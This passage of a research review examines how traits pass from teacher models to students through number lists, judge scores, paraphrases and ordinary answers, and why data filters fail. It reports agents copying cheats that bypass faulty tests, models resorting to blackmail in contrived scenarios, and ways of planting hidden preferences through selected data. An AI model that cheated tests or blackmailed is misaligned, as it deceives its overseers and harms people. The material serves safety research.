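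Vaid's most striking figures are weaker evidence of causation than these results. In live teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But the records they saw contained whatever their team had submitted, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its teammates to cheat too. The networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did, call for the same caution, because Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network. The spread also depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

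Clearing the context and passing on only notes removed most of the effect, as one would expect with fixed weights. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

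### Evidence, imitation or priming

An agent that cheats after seeing a cheat may have inferred that the system allows cheating. It may instead be copying a peer, without inferring anything from the peer's success. Or the code in its context may simply make similar code more probable. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the cheat the same while changing whether the system appears to allow it, then who appears to have written it. Finally, the experimenter has to show the agent related material that neither demonstrates nor approves of cheating.

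Vaid tested the first of these changes most thoroughly. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code was identical, so the drop must come from the information in that line. Some agents also cheated when the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Of the single agents who read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read that sentence. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Both results suggest that agents infer which solutions the system will accept.

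Agents cannot have copied cheats only because they inferred that cheating was allowed, since many copied cheats that had plainly been rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows agents a way to pass the test. Every honest solution fails because the test is faulty, but the cheat contains code that passes. An agent trying to pass can use that code without admiring its author or believing that anyone approves.

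Tests of whether a cheat's source affects copying gave mixed results. For agents working alone, an unattributed working cheat raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat labelled as a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt. A message from the cheater recommending the approach had no effect, while an honest teammate's warning cut cheating from 54 to 18 out of 84. Agents therefore responded to a teammate's warning, but there is little sign that they copied cheats simply because a peer had written them.

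Priming is the least tested of the three. Every agent's instructions mentioned bypassing tests in order to forbid it, and most agents working alone obeyed, so the mention alone evidently doesn't make cheating common. But no condition omitted the mention, so its effect is unknown. The effect of seeing similar code written for a legitimate purpose is also unknown.

The other agent studies leave more of this unresolved. Chataigner and colleagues can distinguish agents that adopt a bias from agents that are merely disrupted, but their main comparison, with and without a biased reply, doesn't show whether an agent treated that reply as evidence or just followed it. All their agents start with the same facts about each case, so a peer's answer can reveal that peer's judgement but no new facts. Weckbecker and colleagues vary the number while keeping the enthusiasm for it the same.

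Experiments with trained students have a similar limitation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if every teacher favours the trait, researchers cannot tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept.

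## Minimal pairs: does the trait travel, or only the word?

An experimenter needs a second teacher to find out whether a student has acquired its teacher's liking for owls or only the concept of owls. The second teacher's prompt should mention owls just as much but express a different attitude. The two teachers form a minimal pair, which is a pair of conditions that differ in only one feature. If their students differ by more than chance would explain, the attitude in the prompt caused the difference.

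Everything else has to match, from the requests for numbers to the test questions. Filtering the replies can break this match, which is easy to overlook. If an owl-hating teacher adds remarks to its lists more often than an owl-loving one, the same filter removes more of the owl-hating teacher's replies, and the two students train on answers to different requests. Keeping only the requests that both teachers answered in the right format would fix this.

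### What changes between two prompts

Comparing a teacher told to love owls with an unprompted one changes several things together. Other comparisons change less:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "You love owls" | No prompt | Attitude, topic, wording and length |
| "You love owls" | "You love lions" | The animal |
| "You love owls" | "You hate owls" | The attitude |
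| "You love owls" | "You have read about owls" | Whether there is an attitude, and some wording |
| "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." | "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." | Which animal each attitude belongs to |

Even comparing love with hate is imperfect, because the word "hate" might make a teacher more negative in general. Adding a teacher that hates lions would help, because its prompt also contains "hate" but doesn't mention owls. The sloth and lemur prompts contain the same words, so a mention of either animal can't explain a difference between them. One prompt puts liking first and the other puts disliking first, but an experimenter can balance this by also running both prompts with their sentences in the opposite order.

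The size of the problem with unprompted comparisons is known for one setting. Kim and Choi gave models prompts about loving one of two animals and had them score lists of numbers or invented words. 96–97% of a prompt's effect on the scores was the same whichever animal it named. If they had compared a sloth-loving model with an unprompted one, nearly all of the difference would have been unrelated to sloths.

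### Students of teachers that hate cats

The plainest test of attitude uses ordinary training on number lists. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles both text and images, served as teacher and student. The teachers' prompts differed only in the words for love and hate, and each teacher produced 100,000 lists. The researchers then asked the students what animal they loved and what animal they hated, and counted how often they named a cat:

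| Model | Names a cat as loved | Names a cat as hated |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of teachers that love cats | 42% | 0% |
| Students of teachers that hate cats | 39% | 20% |

The students of cat-hating teachers named cats as animals they love almost as often as the other students did. If the attitude had passed to them, they would have named cats mainly as animals they hate. The 20% is weak evidence of hatred because it is an average over three students, one of which named a cat 60% of the time while the other two almost never did.

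The results were different for owls and the colour crimson. Students of teachers that hate crimson named it as their favourite colour 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of teachers that love it. For owls, the figures were 0% and 9%. These results suggest that a teacher's attitude may pass to its students for some traits but not for others.

Another possibility is that both attitudes push the student in the same direction, but hate does so more weakly. The students of the hating teachers still gave owls and crimson a higher log-probability than the original model did. Sampled answers change only once the trait is probable enough to compete with the usual favourites, so a modest difference in strength could produce the gap between 3% and 65%. If hatred itself transferred, the student should give owls and crimson a lower probability than a control student does.

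The researchers also used the same students to replace the model that reads prompts in Qwen-Image, an image generator. They then asked for pictures such as "An animal I love" and "The animal I hate the most". With students of cat-loving teachers, the share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points on the love prompts and 25.2 on the hate prompts. With students of cat-hating teachers, it rose by 7.8 and 15.1 points.

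These four numbers allow a sharper test than any one of them. Take the gap between the two kinds of student on the love prompts, and subtract the same gap on the hate prompts:

$$(16.5-7.8)-(25.2-15.1)=-1.4.$$

The result is close to zero. If students had acquired the attitude, the first gap would be positive and the second negative, and the result would be well above zero. Students whose teacher hated cats had a weaker tendency to draw them, whether the prompt mentioned love or hate.

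### A judge that only gives scores

Kim and Choi took minimal pairs further, in a setting where the student never reads or imitates another model's text. The student writes eight lists in response to a request. A judge with a favourite animal scores each list by how probable the judge itself would find it. Training then makes the lists with above-average scores more probable. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the score $r_i$ of list $i$ into an advantage

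$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. After 80 updates the experimenters measure the student's preference.

The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was the student's own base model, given a favourite animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The lists contained invented words, or numbers with two decimal places. The rules banned the animals' names, and a list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group.

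Every run had a twin. The twin started from the same weights and used the same set of requests, but its judge preferred a different animal. Let $B$ be the average log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second over 40 test items. With $\Delta B_1$ for the change in $B$ under the first animal's judge and $\Delta B_2$ for the change under the second's, the measure of transfer is

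$$S=\tfrac12\left(\Delta B_1-\Delta B_2\right).$$

A comparison of sloths with lemurs shows why the twin is needed. Over eight pairs of Llama students trained on numbers, the students with a sloth-loving judge moved by −0.59, towards lemurs, and those with a lemur-loving judge moved by −0.77. Something in the training pushed both groups towards lemurs, but the sloth-loving judge reduced the movement slightly, so $S$ is about +0.09. Without the twin, the −0.59 would have looked like a preference transferring backwards. Across the experiments, the shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the animal.

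Two students, two ways of making a judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals give 48 combinations, or cells. Kim and Choi excluded two because the untrained student broke the rules too often, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of the other 46. They count transfer as established in 18 cells, six of which used numbers. Of the 18, 17 meet a 5% false-discovery rate, a standard meant to keep false positives to about one in twenty findings. A looser count, using a one-sided 5% level, is perhaps more informative. It gave 22 positive results in the judge's direction and two against it, while chance alone would give about two in each direction.

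The effects are much smaller than those in the cat experiment. A typical value of $S$, 0.035, means the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differs by about 7% between the twins. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve cells, and none showed a change that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They have good evidence that something passes from judge to student, but much less evidence that a user would notice the effect.

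One cell also had a leak. When Qwen wrote invented words for the comparison of warblers with slugs, 13–18% of its early lists contained words like "squishy" and "goo", and the slug-loving judge rewarded them. Leaving that cell out doesn't change the result for the other 17. Judges also favoured invented words that shared letters with their own animal's name, which is a subtler trace of the animal. These words have no meaning, but unlike numbers, they can resemble a word like "otter" in spelling.

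The same design works for less innocent traits. Kim and Choi told one judge "You love being harsh" and its twin "You love being gentle", changing only the adjective. They also paired rude with polite and persuasive with neutral, which gave twelve cells of 40 pairs each. By the end of training, transfer was established in six cells. In two of those, the student had moved away from its judge's disposition, so a judge's disposition can affect a student without making the student resemble it. The other four included harshness in Qwen, with both kinds of list.

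### Changing the judge's attitude

For six cells, Kim and Choi repeated the training with "You hate" and then with "You have read about" in place of "You love". Each comparison still involved two animals, so a student whose judge was prompted to hate otters was compared with one whose judge was prompted to hate beavers. This controls for general negativity.

Transfer was established in five of the six cells under love, three under hate and two under the neutral mention. A positive $S$ under hate means that students moved towards the animal their judge hated. Four of the cells show how little the pattern follows a single rule:

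| Student, list and animals | Love | Hate | Have read about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, numbers, sloth and lemur | +0.089 | +0.016 | +0.026 |
| Llama, invented words, warbler and slug | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.021 |
| Qwen, invented words, otter and beaver | +0.038 | +0.053 | +0.002 |
| Qwen, numbers, shrew and cuttlefish | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.006 |

The hate column is not negative, as it would be if the attitude set the direction. The judges' scores showed the same pattern before any training. How much each animal's prompt made a judge prefer larger numbers correlated at 0.86 between the love and hate versions in Llama, and at 0.75 in Qwen. Kim and Choi conclude that the direction comes mostly from having the animal's word in the judge's context at all.

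That is how semantic priming behaves, but here it would be happening in the judge. The student never sees the word. One experiment can thus contain two mechanisms, with a word in the judge's context shifting its scores and the scores then changing the student's weights. A stance test on the judge shows little about how the student learns, except that the student is not absorbing the judge's opinion of the animal.

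Pure priming doesn't fully fit the results either. It predicts that a neutral mention should work as well as love, but with otters and beavers the neutral mention did almost nothing, while hate worked at least as well as love. With warblers and slugs the pattern was reversed. Kim and Choi could partly predict which wording would work from how closely the reworded judge's scores followed the original judge's.

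The counts of five, three and two also somewhat exaggerate the advantage of "love". The results for "love" came from the main grid, where transfer was established in only 18 of 46 cells, so these six look like cells already known to work. If so, some will have had lucky runs with "love", and any rewording would tend to look weaker. Not detecting transfer also doesn't mean there was none, since the effects are small and the number of runs is limited.

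The prompts with swapped attitudes come closest to isolating the preference. With "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and its reverse, the trait's signal in the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its earlier strength. Training in two cells, with 24 pairs of students each, gave an average $S$ of +0.018, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to +0.035. A preference may therefore still pass when the words are the same, but any effect is smaller and harder to detect. The second animal might also interfere. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* describes teachers that loved two colours at once, and often only one colour became more probable in the student than in a control student.

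The results for fine-tuned judges were clearer. Kim and Choi trained some judges on comparisons that always named both animals, changing only which one the judge should prefer. These judges learned the preference and applied it to comparisons they had not seen. Yet on average their students moved slightly away from the preferred animal, while students of the original judges had moved toward it. The gap, 0.040, is unlikely to be chance ($p=0.001$), which suggests that a model can hold a preference without passing it on. But the two sets of training examples differed in format as well as in how often they mentioned each animal, so the missing word association is only one possible reason.

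### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

These tests all change the teacher or judge, but an experimenter can also keep the same teacher and reverse the attitude in the text it has to write. Gisler and colleagues did this with the dolphin-loving teacher whose paraphrases of unrelated sentences had made students favour dolphins. They gave it 1,000 insults to paraphrase, including "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and told it to preserve the intent of each sentence and keep its own views out.

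Students trained on these insulting paraphrases still named the dolphin 18.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher that had paraphrased the same insults. With unrelated sentences, the increase had been 19.1 points. For eagles, the increase was 12.8 points with insults and 11.1 with unrelated sentences. The content of the sentences had almost no effect on how much of the teacher's preference the students acquired.

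The teacher's paraphrases may express some of its affection. Gisler and colleagues call this semantic bleeding and say they cannot fully rule it out. They discarded any paraphrase that an AI judge scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness. A second judge then rejected only 1–2% of the remaining paraphrased insults. When they read the rejected paraphrases, they found seven dolphin insults that the teacher had softened or reversed, about 0.3% of those accepted. No person checked the paraphrases that both judges passed.

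Softened insults explain the main result poorly. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 would contain about 30 of them, and the effect was just as large with sentences that had nothing to do with dolphins. A slightly warmer tone across all the paraphrases is harder to rule out, because a judge that looks for changes in meaning could easily pass a sentence about microscopes that sounds a little more enthusiastic than the original. But general enthusiasm doesn't favour dolphins over eagles, so it would also need some link to the particular animal to explain the result.

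Students of the neutral teacher trained on the same insults and did not come to like dolphins any less. The insults therefore had little effect of their own, and the experiment does not show that a hidden signal overpowers explicit content. Gisler and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that may put little pressure on a model's own preferences. Insults written as the student's own opinions could have a larger effect.

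The experiment also had no dolphin-hating teacher. The teacher with the trait had a system prompt and the neutral one had none, so the 18.1 points combine the effects of the topic, the attitude and the presence of a prompt. Comparing a dolphin-hating teacher and an eagle-loving one, each paraphrasing the same sentences, would separate these effects. The reported intervals cover variation between the 50 test questions but not between repeated training runs. Variation between runs matters here because the effects differ so much between animals, with no significant effect for the owl, the usual example in this field.

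### Does the signal carry meaning?

If the student usually picks up the topic but not the attitude, the lists must contain some information about the topic. Researchers disagree about whether this information has any meaning. Hadley and Gultepe argue that it is noise. On their account, the teacher works like a random network, turning a prompt about owls into a slight shift in its numbers for reasons unrelated to owls. The student can use the shift only because it has the same random connections as the teacher.

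Their main evidence is that transfer grew when they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. They reason that noise should weaken a signal that depends on connections learned from text, because it obscures those connections, but strengthen a signal that depends on accidental connections, because it adds more of them.

The first step of this argument is doubtful. Hadley and Gultepe chose noise levels at which the models could still follow instructions, and the noise barely changed the models' animal preferences. Most learned associations must have survived as well, so there was no strong reason to expect a meaningful signal to fade. The second step is also incomplete, because noise could have increased transfer through any kind of connection, either by making the teacher respond more strongly to its prompt or by making the student easier to change.

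Giving the teacher and student different noise would be a much more informative test, which Hadley and Gultepe mention but did not run. If the accidental features added by the noise carry the extra signal, the extra transfer should vanish, because the student no longer shares those features. If noise merely makes models easier to influence, much of the extra transfer should remain. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they ran only one version of the test, generally with eight animals, and that it does not prove noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

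They write that if the teacher is a random network, there is no guarantee that prompts about tigers and lions will produce similar data. There would then be no particular reason for related traits to transfer together. Others have since tested this implication more or less directly.

They do travel together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measures what happens to every trait in a set when the teacher has just one of them. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the entry in the trait-transfer matrix is

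$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{student of }z}(z'\mid q)}{P_{\text{base}}(z'\mid q)}\right],$$

averaged over ten questions $q$. With 30 colours the matrix has 900 entries. The 30 on the diagonal are what other studies measure, namely how much a teacher that likes emerald makes its student say "emerald".

Some changes happen whichever colour the teacher prefers. Blue was the base model's favourite colour by far, and its probability fell early in training under 29 of the 30 teachers. The researchers therefore subtract each row's and each column's average and add back the overall average, which serves the same purpose as Kim and Choi's twin runs. They then compare transfer between related colours, such as two reds or two greens, with transfer between unrelated ones.

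Related traits gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 conditions, which covered five models, several kinds of carrier, and sets of colours, animals and cities. The broad pattern barely depended on the carrier. For animals, the transfers between groups when the teacher produced numbers correlated at 0.96 with those when it produced randomly chosen tokens.

In about 75% of cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own, and in 56% a trait from the same group did. When the teacher liked vermilion, its student was about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" but only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion", so counting only "vermilion" answers would have suggested that transfer had failed.

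These clusters don't show that the numbers themselves have a readable meaning. Even if the data taught the student only "emerald", through an arbitrary code, "green" could still rise because the two colours are closely connected inside the student. Training another student openly to answer "emerald" and measuring which other colours rise would show how much of the clustering arises this way.

Probably not all of it does, since the teachers' outputs were related too. Transfer between two colours tended to be stronger when they shifted a teacher's number probabilities in similar ways. After ordinary fine-tuning on numbers, the correlation was 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for both cities and animals. These correlations would be hard to explain if similar prompts shifted the teacher's probabilities at random.

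The two findings are compatible if an arbitrary code can preserve similarity. A simple letter-substitution cipher does this. It makes "cat" and "cats" unreadable, but the two results still differ by only one letter. For a model, let $v_z$ be the shift that a prompt about trait $z$ causes in the teacher's activations, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small shift into changes in the log-odds of each number. Then

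$$Jv_{\text{emerald}}-Jv_{\text{green}}=J\left(v_{\text{emerald}}-v_{\text{green}}\right).$$

Even if the entries of $J$ are accidents of one model's weights, the numbers will shift in similar ways as long as the two prompts cause similar shifts and $J$ doesn't greatly magnify the difference between them. Hadley and Gultepe rely on a result about deep random networks that scramble similar inputs, but that result may not apply to small shifts in a trained model.

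On this view, the meaning lies in how the teacher represents its prompt and how the student answers, while the link between them through the numbers is arbitrary. Blank and colleagues provide causal support. When they removed a single direction from a prompted teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, nearly all transfer disappeared, and adding that direction to an unprompted model produced some transfer. The question remains open because Hadley and Gultepe could not recover a working direction from a prompted teacher's lists in their own models.

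The view also predicts that different models should have similar clusters of traits but different number codes. The clusters were moderately to strongly similar across the five models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. The codes seem to differ. Kim and Choi ranked twelve animals by how much each animal's prompt made a judge prefer larger numbers. The rankings in Llama and Qwen were unrelated (correlation −0.10), and neither followed the animals' real sizes. They also did not establish transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

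### Transfer without a biased teacher's text

Removing the teacher can isolate the arbitrary link further. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, replaced the teacher's lists with numbers between 0 and 999 from an ordinary random number generator. Because the generator had no favourite animal, the numbers could not contain hints of one that a filter had missed.

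They created the preference by choosing which numbers the student would learn from. First they trained a student on all the numbers. Then they estimated, for each number in the replies, whether training on it pushed that student towards naming the elephant. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on number $t$, and $q$ is a direction built from the gradients for the answer "elephant" minus the average for 16 other animals, the estimate is the dot product

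$$I_t=g_t\cdot q.$$

Finally, they trained a fresh student on the same lists but masked the numbers with the lowest scores. The student still sees the masked numbers as context but isn't trained to predict them.

Llama-3.2-1B originally named the elephant in 17% of its answers. After training with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked, it did so in 80%. Masking the most pro-elephant 27% lowered the rate to close to zero, and masking numbers at random left it near 17%. These students form an unusually clean minimal pair because they read identical text and trained on equally many numbers, differing only in which numbers those were.

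The effect was spread across many numbers rather than a special handful. When Long and Paulo masked each tenth of the ranking in turn, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% with the most pro-elephant tenth masked to 50% with the most anti-elephant tenth masked. This differs from Schrodi and colleagues' account of ordinary number lists, in which a small set of divergence tokens produces most of the effect. Which numbers worked best varied between models, even those made by the same recipe with different seeds or data orders, as one would expect of accidental links.

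The information about elephants came from the ranking, which Long and Paulo computed from the answer they wanted. When they ranked the numbers using the original model instead of the trained student, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the share only to about 25–28%. So the experiment shows that well-chosen meaningless numbers are enough to install a preference, but it doesn't show that a cat-loving teacher's lists work the same way.

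Selecting whole examples can have a similar result. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* cites Aden-Ali and colleagues' *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) as evidence that data selection can also pass on hidden traits. The matching control is a random sample of the same size from the same collection. If the trait appears only after training on the selected examples, the selection must be the cause, even though no teacher with the trait wrote any of them.

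Filtering is also a form of selection in the ordinary experiment. A filter that removes lists containing numbers linked to cats, such as 9 or 18, changes which numbers the student learns to predict. If experimenters filter only the cat-loving teacher's lists, the two students will differ in how their data was filtered as well as in their teacher. They therefore need to apply the same filter to the neutral teacher's lists, even though that teacher has no cat preference to filter out.

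## Swapping the model, the prompts and the responses

An experimenter can swap three parts of a student's training: the base model, the prompts, and the responses to those prompts. Studies of number lists usually swap only the responses, by giving the teacher a different preference. That works when the experimenters planted the trait themselves. If an unwanted trait turns up in a finished model, they first have to find out which part of the training it came from.

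Let $Y(b,p,r)$ be how strongly the student shows the trait when it starts from base model $b$ and trains on prompts $p$ with responses written by model $r$. Two options for each part give eight combinations, and a full factorial experiment runs all of them. It measures the effect of each part and also the interactions, meaning whether the effect of one part depends on another. For two base models and two teachers, with the same prompts throughout, the interaction is

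$$\left[Y(b_1,p,r_1)-Y(b_1,p,r_2)\right]-\left[Y(b_2,p,r_1)-Y(b_2,p,r_2)\right].$$

Suppose $r_1$ is a version of $b_1$ with the trait and $r_2$ is a neutral version of $b_1$. The first bracket then measures ordinary transfer, and the second measures transfer to a student with a different base model. If the trait passes only between models that share their weights, the second bracket is zero.

### Three traits of Gemini 3 Flash

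In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team used part of this design in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The team wanted to know why removing examples of a behaviour from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data so often fails to remove the behaviour.

AI raters scored three traits. Date confusion is doubt that the year is 2026, measured on 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. The blackmail score is how often the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Negative emotion is the intensity of feeling, from 0 to 10, that the model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

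The team compared the training of Gemini 3 Flash, which has all three traits, with that of Olmo 3, an open model that does not. They fixed 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of responses to them. The first and last rows below are the two original pipelines, with their own training data:

| Base model | Prompts | Responses | Date confusion | Blackmail | Negative emotion |
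|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes | Yes | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Olmo's | No | No | Lower |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | Olmo's | No | No | Lowest |

The second and third rows differ only in the responses, so the responses must account for the difference in date confusion and blackmail. Olmo's responses came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 produced the same pattern, so a quirk of Olmo's data is unlikely to explain it.

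Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the responses. But the first two rows differ in more than their prompts, because Gemini's original training responses may not resemble single answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team could not tell whether the prompts themselves mattered or whether Gemini's own prompts had led to frustrated responses.

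The blackmail rate in the last row is hard to interpret. Olmo almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail, so the low rate may reflect limited ability.

These are four of the eight combinations. The team did not train Olmo's base model on Gemini's responses, so the study can't show whether those responses would pass date confusion to any model or only to another Gemini.

### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

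The team then mixed the two sets of responses, picking Gemini's or Olmo's at random for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, so replacing a random 7% of them should make little difference.

The effect of replacing 7% of the responses depended heavily on which ones were replaced. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed date confusion. Similarly, replacing the responses to 540 prompts that involved roleplay removed blackmail. Deleting either group of prompts instead had almost no effect.

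The full pattern for date confusion makes sense of this:

| Responses to the date prompts | Gemini's responses elsewhere | Olmo's responses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Confused | Confused |
| None (prompts deleted) | Confused | Not confused |
| Olmo's | Not confused | Not confused |

Deletion tests whether the student would still acquire the trait without those examples. It would, because Gemini's other responses are enough. Replacement tests whether it matters who answers those prompts, and it also gives the student something new, namely examples of a model handling dates without confusion. Write $Y(G,G)$ for the result with Gemini's responses to the date prompts and to all the others, $O$ for Olmo's responses and $\varnothing$ for deletion. Then

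$$Y(G,G)-Y(O,G)=\left[Y(G,G)-Y(\varnothing,G)\right]+\left[Y(\varnothing,G)-Y(O,G)\right].$$

The first bracket, the effect of deletion, is close to zero. Nearly all of the effect comes from adding Olmo's responses, which is the second bracket. The left-hand column of the table alone would therefore be poor evidence that Gemini's date responses cause date confusion. The right-hand column is better evidence, because the trait appeared when Gemini's date responses were added to a set otherwise written by Olmo.

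A developer who wants to know whether a filter will work needs the deletion result. Replacement is more useful for finding data that can control a trait, and it keeps the prompts and the amount of data the same.

The roleplay explanation of blackmail is less certain than the date explanation of date confusion, because almost every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail. Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, in which one of the models had refused a request, raised the rate of blackmail.

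Open models show the same contrast between deletion and replacement. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of a similar test. Training Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's responses to 20,000 ordinary prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved roleplay left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma's responses to those prompts with responses from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails cut it to 9%.

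Counterexamples also reduced a trait that the training data barely covered. Qwen3.5-9B often denies documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A Llama student was trained on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after a filter removed the only four examples flagged as sensitive. The student still denied about 35% of such facts, compared with 1% before this training. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

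### Does transfer between base models rule out subliminal learning?

Google DeepMind counts its result as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. This evidence isn't decisive, because subliminal learning can occur between different base models, though usually only weakly.

Tang and colleagues measured how much weaker the transfer is when teacher and student come from different models. Among Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and data order. The gap was smaller in OLMo-1B, where the gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and training text.

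Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same one million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Blank and colleagues attribute such weaker transfer between models to parts of the steering vector that are specific to one model.

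In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs trained this way. Some of this transfer has a more ordinary explanation, because the student could learn directly from the probability the teacher gave to "bear", even where the text never used the word. In a version that kept only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing animal names from the calculation left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

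How strongly a trait transfers between base models is more informative than whether it transfers at all. Date confusion and blackmail both remained clearly visible in Gemini 3 Flash, which would be surprising if they depended entirely on shared weights. However, two Gemini models may share much of their training data, so they are probably more alike than Qwen and Llama. A teacher made from Gemini 3 Flash itself would be a useful comparison. If it passed on date confusion much more strongly than an equally confused Gemini 3.1 Pro teacher, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much shared weights contribute.

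### Traits in ordinary answers

Transfer between base models can be much stronger when the training data is ordinary language. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teachers with a favourite person, country or religion give short answers to everyday requests. They filtered out references to the favourite and trained students from several model families on the rest. After training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher whose favourite was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as a favourite in 96% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers named him in 0%.

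Gemma-4-12B, from the same family as the teacher, reached only 6% when the favourite was Reagan. When the favourite was Catholicism, it reached 38%, compared with 12% for Qwen. Being close to the teacher's family doesn't predict how strongly this kind of trait transfers.

The prompts mattered a lot. For Catholicism, 5,000 examples with open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, brought the student above 50%, while 5,000 with moderately open-ended prompts left it below 20%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and topics from their pretraining text, and that open-ended prompts give the teacher more opportunity to express them. An AI judge caught some such hints in the data from a teacher that loved the United Kingdom, including "bin liners" in a list of things people forget for a party. Weaker hints could pass such a filter and still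 add up over thousands of examples. If so, the student is learning from content that is hard to see, rather than learning subliminally in the strict sense.

Self-identification is an especially clear case of a shared association. After training on 1,000 everyday answers from Claude Sonnet 4, with all mentions of models and AI companies removed, the OLMo-3-32B base model identified itself as Claude in 53% of responses, compared with 3% after training on human answers to the same questions. Recent models' pretraining text contains many AI-written passages, so a model can learn which style goes with which name. Pythia, an older model, did not pick up its teacher's identity. Rewriting Claude's answers in clipped "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three chat models tested.

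A student model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting its opinions. A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40% of the time but kept its own positions on politically sensitive questions about China. Other traits can also transfer without the name. Qwen models were trained on responses from a Gemma model that expresses a lot of negative emotion. When every response naming Gemma or Google was left out, the students no longer identified as Gemma but were just as negative. Adopting the teacher's identity therefore can't explain their negativity.

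### Attitudes to harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) combined a change of base model with a near-minimal pair. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one more inclined to avoid it. They had both teachers answer the same science and reasoning questions and kept only the questions both got right. They then tested students on ManagerBench, in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

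Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of cases after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. The figures for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B were 52% and 28%. The teachers differed by 31 percentage points, and the gaps for the two students were 28 and 24 points, so much of the teachers' difference passed to students with different base models through answers to questions unrelated to safety.

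The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small, and the Granite teachers differed little from each other. The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers, so a smaller difference between teachers explains little of the weaker transfer with Mistral. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause.

Neutral models also paraphrased the answers before training. In all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's students still avoided harm more often. This suggests that the trait passes through something in the answers that several models can pick up, such as small differences in emphasis, rather than through one model's accidental connections.

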